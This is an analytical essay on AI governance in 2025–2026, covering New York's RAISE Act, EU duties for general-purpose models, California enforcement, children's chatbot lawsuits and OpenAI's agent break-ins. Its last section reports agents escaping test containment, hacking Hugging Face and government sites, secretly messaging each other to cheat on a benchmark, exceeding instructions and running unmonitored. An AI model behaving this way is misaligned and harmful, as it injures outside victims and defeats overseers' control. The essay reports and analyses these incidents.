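New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, the figures given in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

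New York's thresholds are now the same as California's, and large developers must publish a safety framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the main difference in reporting is that New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. But New York's definition of loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, so its faster deadline probably wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so journalists can't use those laws to get them, and officials may know about an incident that voters never hear of.

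New York does more to build an agency. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 with DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. A new research centre at Binghamton University will also evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to a Chinese-language report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Such a review could catch vague promises before a company relies on them. But DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, so it may have few staff for this work when the law takes effect.

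The same report claims that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the act for a year, then announced their support a month after Hochul signed it. By then its terms were much easier to accept. At the New York City Council's October hearing, the companies would not promise to stop a release automatically if a model failed an independent safety test, which is roughly the duty the legislature had removed from the act.

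### Duties for general-purpose models in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

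Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

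These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The US Commerce Department took similar action against Anthropic in June 2026, but the Commission's grounds are set out in a published statute and the company can challenge the decision in court.

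The EU postponed other parts of the act. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and delayed those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028. It also gave providers of existing systems a few more months to start marking AI-generated content. The deadlines for general-purpose models did not change, so the delay weakened protection against ordinary AI harms more than it weakened oversight of frontier developers.

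### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office appears to have fined nobody in the first four months of its powers, but this is not very informative because European investigations of large technology companies usually take years. New York cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act, though its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

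California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had begun preparing for enforcement around the time it became law, with plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. After the Hugging Face break-in, he opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

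Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

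The maximum penalty per violation in this suit is 1/400 of SB 53's, so the older laws must be attractive for another reason, probably the court orders and the profits. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 makes that punishable only if the policies are part of the company's published framework.

Four days earlier, advocacy groups including Public Citizen had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not penalties. Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that mainly allege a danger to everyone. If the groups succeed, developers will face enforcement by parties other than the attorney general.

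### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could override state AI laws like these. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with rules the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on court rulings, funding pressure or Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would replace many state rules. Cruz's draft in September 2026 would also have overridden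 them, but it stalled, and by early December Congress had not passed any general override.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also bars cities and counties in California from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national standard, because complying with several slightly different reporting systems takes time without making a model safer. The argument is much weaker when the national standard imposes fewer duties than the laws it replaces.

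### Whether weak laws lead to strong ones

None of these laws is symbolic action, but SB 53 could still reassure voters while officials rarely use it, a pattern Edelman described. Its supporters would reply that Newsom would sign only a modest law and that later legislators can build on it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, calls SB 53 a "critical first step", mainly because the law produces evidence about AI risks that governments need before they can write good rules. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the state office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic, so the report's advice may reach both the state and the industry. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank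 generally wary of regulation, also recommends starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

California's SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary practice can become law. According to its opening findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was inconsistent. The legislature then made the frameworks compulsory and attached a penalty. New York followed with similar rules, as did Illinois, whose law starts in 2027. SB 53 is a better example than the DNA-screening policy Leung cited because its enforcer and penalty are clear.

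There is much less evidence that weak laws become stronger. Duties and penalties shrank between SB 1047 and the final SB 53, and between the first version of New York's law and the amended one. California's compromise became a model for other states, but it also gave New York's governor a lower standard to negotiate towards. The laws have so far spread to more places without becoming stricter. If a legislature raised the penalty or restored audits after the Hugging Face break-in, that would be much better evidence that weak laws are a first step. California's lawmakers can try to do this when they meet in 2027.

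They should have some official evidence by then. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a separate duty to recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general use regulations to change who the law covers, but now the legislature has to act on the recommendation. Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's first summary includes few or none of those cases, lawmakers will have a clear reason to widen the definition of an incident.

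## Lawsuits and public pressure over children's use of chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son took his own life in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots playing invented characters. That October she sued the company, its two founders and Google, and other families later sued too. Garcia could show a loss of her own, which advocacy groups may struggle to do when they sue AI developers over a danger to everyone. If outside pressure can change AI companies at all, it should have done so here, because the victims were identifiable and politicians in both parties wanted to be seen helping them.

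### The families' cases in court

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that an app is not a product under liability law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a digest of court dockets. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, rather than about the ideas expressed in it. Other families could therefore sue over a missing safeguard without asking a court to judge the chatbot's words.

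No trial followed. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and in October Garcia and three other families permanently dismissed their federal suits. The terms are not on the docket. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. A private settlement may cost a company a great deal, but it has less effect on competitors because they cannot tell how much it cost or which design choice a jury would have condemned.

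The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many similar suits are now before one California court. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced more suits that October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

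States have sued too: Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints. The complaints' main charge is that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and wanted rules for the whole industry, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. By contrast, 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. So concern about children is more reliably bipartisan than support for any particular lawsuit.

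### What the companies changed, and when

Much of the pressure came within nine weeks in 2025. The Raines sued on 26 August. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children, using a power that does not require it to allege that anyone has broken the law. A Colorado family whose 13-year-old daughter had died sued Character.AI on 15 September, and the next day Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. The hearing gave the parents a national audience but did not make the companies answer, because no executive from OpenAI or Character.AI testified. On 13 October Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots. On 28 October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

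The two companies made most of their important changes around this time.

| Change | Pressure shortly before | Another likely reason | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024: stricter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | Garcia's suit, the same week | Work already under way | No |
| Character.AI, December 2024: a separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families, three days earlier | Work begun after the first suit | No |
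| OpenAI, September 2025: parental controls | The Raines' suit, the FTC inquiry, the Senate hearing | Two attorneys general were reviewing its plan to restructure | No |
| Character.AI, November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s | The FTC inquiry, the hearing, SB 243, the GUARD Act | Minors were a small share of its users | No |
| OpenAI, January 2026: software that estimates users' ages | SB 243 taking effect, more lawsuits | Plans to offer adult content | No |
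| OpenAI, August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit, a trial of Meta | Sales to schools | In part |

The timing of the companies' changes is weaker evidence that public pressure caused them than it appears. Six events put pressure on the companies between 26 August and 28 October 2025, so a change made on a random day in that period would have come, on average, about ten days after the most recent one. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, but it is very unlikely to have planned the ban in a day. It announced its teenage model three days after the Texas suit, which is too little time to build one.

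When Character.AI announced the ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits, though a company being sued has good reason not to credit the plaintiffs. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called the steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than those of its peers. The ban probably cost the company less than that description suggests. In late 2026 it had more than 21 million American accounts, of which about 2.1 million belonged to people registered as minors. Even if minors' share was somewhat higher before the ban, the ban did not put most of the business at risk.

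OpenAI's reasons for acting are harder to separate. It described plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued, and released them a month later. But in early September, before the release, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could obstruct the company's planned restructuring, had also written to it about child safety. OpenAI announced its age-estimation plan on the day of the Senate hearing. Four weeks later, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and to sell such material OpenAI would need to know which users were children even without pressure from the Senate.

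ChatGPT for Teens gives teenagers hints on homework instead of answers, which Ortutay (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* could also help OpenAI sell to schools. It blocks romantic chats and limits discussion of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* presents the launch as the latest in a series of safety measures. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) places it amid a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, which is compatible with OpenAI's account.

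Even allowing for these other motives, outside pressure probably caused a good part of the change. Two companies with different products added protections for minors within a few months, mostly before any law required them to, and after years when they could have done so but hadn't. The pressure seems to have affected the timing most clearly. Commercial motives may have had more influence on which protections the companies chose.

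### The laws that followed

SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and try to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the chatbot law is stronger in this respect.

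Several of SB 243's duties, however, apply only when the company knows a user is a minor, which gives a company little reason to find out. Legislators had also removed from the bill a ban on reward techniques that encourage heavy use. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably harm them, because he thought it could amount to a total ban for minors.

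New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when it unanimously passed a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a chatbot company could commit one violation for every child. Suppose a company with 2.1 million underage American accounts ignored the ban, and 6% of those children lived in New York. If a court counted each account once, the maximum fine would be about $3 billion. No court is likely to impose that, but the sum shows why modest fines can deter harm to many individual users more easily than they can deter a single dangerous release.

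Companies have tried to shape these laws as well as obey them. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are pushing for wording that exempts some of their most important products. Legislators who agree to such an exemption can still announce a child-safety law.

Congress has advanced several bills but enacted none. In the spring of 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* described the GUARD Act, which had eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors, as more likely to become law than most AI bills. In June the House passed a package of online child-safety measures by a wide margin, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee approved four proposals of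 its own, some on chatbots, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, unveiled a new bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, on 23 June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Five weeks later, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed another bipartisan bill, which would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children (News 12 Westchester, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

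Research on credit claiming would predict several overlapping bills, since each sponsor gets something to announce. But the House and Senate also disagree about how strict the rules for companies should be, even though they agree that children need protection. A legislator who thinks the House package is too weak therefore has a sincere reason to write another bill.

### Whether the safeguards worked

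The best outside test of ChatGPT for Teens is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The institute ran a set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, before the launch. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all.

Some protections held up, including the refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. Others did not:

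- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly created accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.
- ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases in which it should have referred the user to crisis support.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

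OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before its parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The timing could explain the missing alerts, although the institute says it confirmed its accounts were enrolled in the new mode. It would not explain the missed referrals or the failure to detect a self-declared 13-year-old, because neither depends on a parent's settings. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for minors even though it has a motive to be lenient, since it takes money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

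The test's invented conversations may differ from those of a real teenager in distress, and comparing results from before and after the launch cannot separate the effect of the new mode from that of other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that month. But an alert that arrives only after weeks of alarming messages could be worse than no alert if it gives parents false confidence, which is what the institute worries about.

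There is less evidence about Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that the app's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025, in a lawsuit that was not fully public until October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get the same behaviour a year later and couldn't. One reporter's failure to reproduce the behaviour is consistent with the new measures working, but it is weak evidence that the company has fixed the problem.

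### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The families' lawsuits added legal costs to a business that was already weak. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that it had also struggled to earn revenue, and that its founders and dozens of staff had left for Google in 2024.

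The bankruptcy led to a new dispute over children's data. The company planned to sell private chat histories along with the app, and the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They said a buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale, Giella reports.

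On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would buy the app for more than $32 million, and that no under-18 user's account or data would transfer. The states had objected to specific terms, a judge could refuse the sale, and the company changed the terms before the hearing, due on 7 and 8 December. This is one of the clearest successes in the episode, although the buyer may have wanted to avoid the legal risk of owning children's conversations anyway.

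The exclusion presumably misses children who registered as adults. The announcement says only that the buyer is committed to "high safety and privacy standards", and doesn't promise that the new owner will keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors. In most states no law would stop the buyer from readmitting teenagers, so the ban could end when the management that adopted it leaves.

### Research on publicity and companies

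Studies of other industries suggest when publicity changes what companies do. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) examined press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace-safety regulator. From 2009, its offices generally issued a press release when the penalties from an inspection passed a cut-off, which was $40,000 or $45,000 in most regions. Workplaces just above the cut-off were probably much like those just below it except for the publicity, so Johnson could compare what happened around each.

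After a press release about an offender, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations than those near an unpublicised offender. They also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the regulator would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have acted mainly because they feared how their workers would respond.

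This suggests that exposing Character.AI could have made other chatbot companies more careful. But the press releases described violations that official inspectors had found, and neighbouring employers could look up the detailed rules that had been broken. A chatbot company that reads about a confidential settlement learns much less about what to avoid.

Routine local press coverage also seems to matter. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) compared the facilities of listed companies in places that lost a newspaper with facilities elsewhere, before and after the closures. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The rise in violations is small, but the rise in penalties suggests that violations became more serious. Both figures may understate the change, because the study could count only violations that regulators caught, and regulators sometimes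 learn of violations from newspapers.

Most frontier developers get plenty of press attention. National reporters cover every launch, and editors want to print parents' accounts of a death. The press is less likely to cover duller questions, such as whether an alert introduced in September still works the following June. The newspaper study is evidence that this routine coverage restrains companies too.

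Companies can also respond to bad publicity by promoting themselves. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts announced against American companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's "prosocial claims", press releases that advertised its good works or values. Companies made significantly more of these claims after a boycott began, especially when the boycott got a lot of media attention. The claims did not have to address the complaint. A company accused of mistreating workers could announce a gift to a children's hospital, which would give newspapers something favorable to report alongside the accusation.

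A good test of a chatbot company's response is whether it gave anything up. Character.AI ended a popular feature for a whole group of users. OpenAI gave up much less by adding parental alerts, which also let it tell parents that it is watching for danger. That doesn't make the alerts a sham, but it is a reason to check whether they work before giving OpenAI credit.

### Objections to age rules

A company that must treat children differently has to find out which users are children. The GUARD Act would make chatbot companies freeze existing accounts until users proved their age, for example with a government document or a face scan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group quoted in Reason, warns that "every chatbot interaction could feasibly be linked to your verified identity". People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, so a leak could be very damaging. An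 identity-checking company used by TikTok and Uber has already left personal data exposed for more than a year.

Estimating ages from behaviour avoids asking everyone for a document, but it makes mistakes. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. As an illustration, if 900 million of them are adults and the software wrongly classes 2% of those adults as children, 18 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's version. Setting the software to class fewer people as children would help those adults, but it would let more children through, and the institute's tests suggest that some already get through.

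The speech objection is also serious. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it allowed Texas to require age checks for pornography sites. A ban on AI companions falls between those cases. Judge Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, and the settlement left open whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. A state that bans companions outright takes a larger legal risk than one that requires crisis referrals.

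In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) sees a "moral panic" behind many of the nearly 100 state bills introduced so far. Ambrose wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. It prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, partly because bans cut children off from useful tools. The argument is reasonable for homework help. It is weaker as a case for relying on parents, because OpenAI's parental controls work only if both parent and teenager opt in, and a teenager in the most trouble may be the least likely to agree.

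Another worry is that visible harm to children draws attention away from dangers that are harder to see. There is some evidence of this in Congress, where the House passed a child-safety package in June but neither chamber held a recorded vote on any of September's bills on the most dangerous models. A legislator with limited time can understand a dead child's chat history without technical help, and may feel that a child-safety bill has dealt with AI.

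But child safety has also helped frontier regulation. In July 2025, the Senate removed the proposed restrictions on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort with Democrat Maria Cantwell, argued that the restrictions would let technology companies "exploit kids". The vote preserved the states' power to pass every kind of AI law, and California used that power to pass SB 53 two months later. In October, eight states filed complaints that cover both harm to teenagers and AI agents that hack other companies. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a separate count on how OpenAI tests its agents.

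This alliance may not last. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety laws. If Congress makes the same exception, it could override SB 53 while telling parents that their children's protections are safe. Senators like Blackburn would then have less reason to object.

### Why dangerous capabilities are harder to control this way

Companies could not withhold the evidence from the families, because the conversations were on their children's devices. In the first section's hospital example, only the developer had the evidence. Outsiders can also repeat a child-safety test with few resources. The Youth AI Safety Institute needed ordinary accounts and patience, whereas testing a model for hacking or weapons skills takes specialists, secure facilities and often the company's permission.

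Courts could also act under existing wrongful-death and consumer-protection law while legislators were still arguing. Someone who was endangered but not harmed by a reckless test has no comparable claim.

The remedies also required little sacrifice. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings and filters on an existing model, and Character.AI gave up a minority of its users. Neither company had to delay its best model or let a competitor get ahead. Companies under the same pressure also have a reason to want rules that cover their competitors. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child protections in a settlement that the Associated Press valued at $18 billion, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Such rules would be harder to get for delaying dangerous models, because some rivals are in China, outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

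Finally, harm to children occurs in separate cases, and each new one gives reporters a reason to return to the subject and a court another chance to rule. A company that lets its safeguards weaken can therefore expect renewed public and legal pressure. The worst accidents with a highly capable model might not follow a series of smaller cases. Regulators would then have to act on near misses, which companies can more easily keep secret.

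## OpenAI's agent break-ins in 2026 and what followed

OpenAI had several near misses of this kind in the summer of 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, got out of the closed environments where the company was training or testing them. Some entered systems belonging to other companies and to governments. No one appears to have suffered physical harm, and the agents took little private data. But the public did not hear about some incidents for months, and OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs before the most serious one.

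### What the agents did

The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol some of it. The agents reached the internet through flaws in software that OpenAI ran internally, collected login details that strangers had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July.

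The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most already had the answer they needed, but many carried on because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical".

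In June an OpenAI agent had also got past restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

*OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) lists three American targets: the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Education. The agents seem to have gathered only public information, but they went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that they reposted the SEC information elsewhere on the internet. In another case, they used access keys meant for developers. Condon places the keys in the Education Department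 incident, but *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) connects them with the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Who knew and who told the public

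| Incident | When OpenAI knew | Who told the public first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet during training, late May | An internal team saw it at about the time | OpenAI, 26 August | About three months |
| Medicare statistics website, June | By September, when the authorities learned of it | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | About three months after the event |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | One day from OpenAI's discovery to its admission |
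| American government websites, summer | By 25 September | OpenAI, 25 September | Weeks or months after the events |
| A research model contacts an outside chatbot, 20 September | Within 20 minutes | OpenAI, 25 September | Five days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which nobody had yet connected to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, after one of its own security alerts led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials, so it would probably have learned the truth without the public notice. But OpenAI may have admitted its role after only a day because Hugging Face had already investigated and could confirm the match immediately, and because OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role quiet once the victim had gone public.

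The Medicare case went more slowly. The Australian authorities learned of the June incident only in September, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement later that month. Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, but the government may have caused some of the delay itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra.

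By the time of the September incidents, OpenAI had a procedure for investigating "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models and publishing reports on it, and had already released six. This probably helps explain why the public heard about the 20 September escape within five days. However, OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, and readers cannot tell what it has left out.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

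Staff had at least three chances to stop the activity before it reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the system offline and repaired the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

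OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. It also accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

The New York Times reported that, months before the break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. House Democrats cited this account in a letter of 29 October, which was mainly about researchers OpenAI had dismissed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Reuters had also reported that monitoring systems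 were off during earlier OpenAI tests.

Both accounts can be true, because they concern different warnings. OpenAI says staff noticed particular agents misbehaving but the news was not passed on far enough, while the newspaper says executives were told about missing monitors and preferred speed. Clearer rules for passing on alerts could fix the first problem, but they would do little about executives who hear a warning and reject it.

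OpenAI's analysis suggests that the two employees had identified the right weakness. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

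Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The sightings in May, the June alert and the executives' reply to their staff were outside that period. The reviewers could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in more detail than the managers', and the public has no independent account of who set aside which warning.

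### Letters, lawsuits and reporting laws

On 10 August House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had admitted to break-ins of its own. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and the one to Anthropic had 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The group writing to OpenAI, led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked how the company had monitored its agents during testing and whether the models had evaded safety controls. The signatories also wanted hearings, but as members of the minority party they could not call them or issue subpoenas.

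OpenAI replied on 31 August, but according to the lawmakers, the reply did not mention the two employees' warnings. OpenAI risked little by leaving them out, since even a false answer might not have been a crime. The federal law on false statements to Congress covers official committee investigations, and a letter from individual members probably isn't one. The lawmakers knew about the omission only because journalists had found out about the warnings separately.

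No change can be traced to the August letters, but they produced a written answer that later investigators can compare with OpenAI's internal records. The Hugging Face break-in also prompted a Senate investigation. From January, Democratic committee chairs could subpoena the employees' original messages and the executives' replies.

Incident-reporting laws played almost no part. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and New York's law was not yet in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European reporting duty may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had never put that model on the market. European regulators might have a better argument that the duty covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.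 No European regulator is known to have acted against OpenAI under a reporting rule by early December.

State attorneys general went to court instead. Florida, whose case began in June, made a further request to the court on 28 September, but this did not prevent OpenAI from releasing a new flagship model in November. California did not sue until that month.

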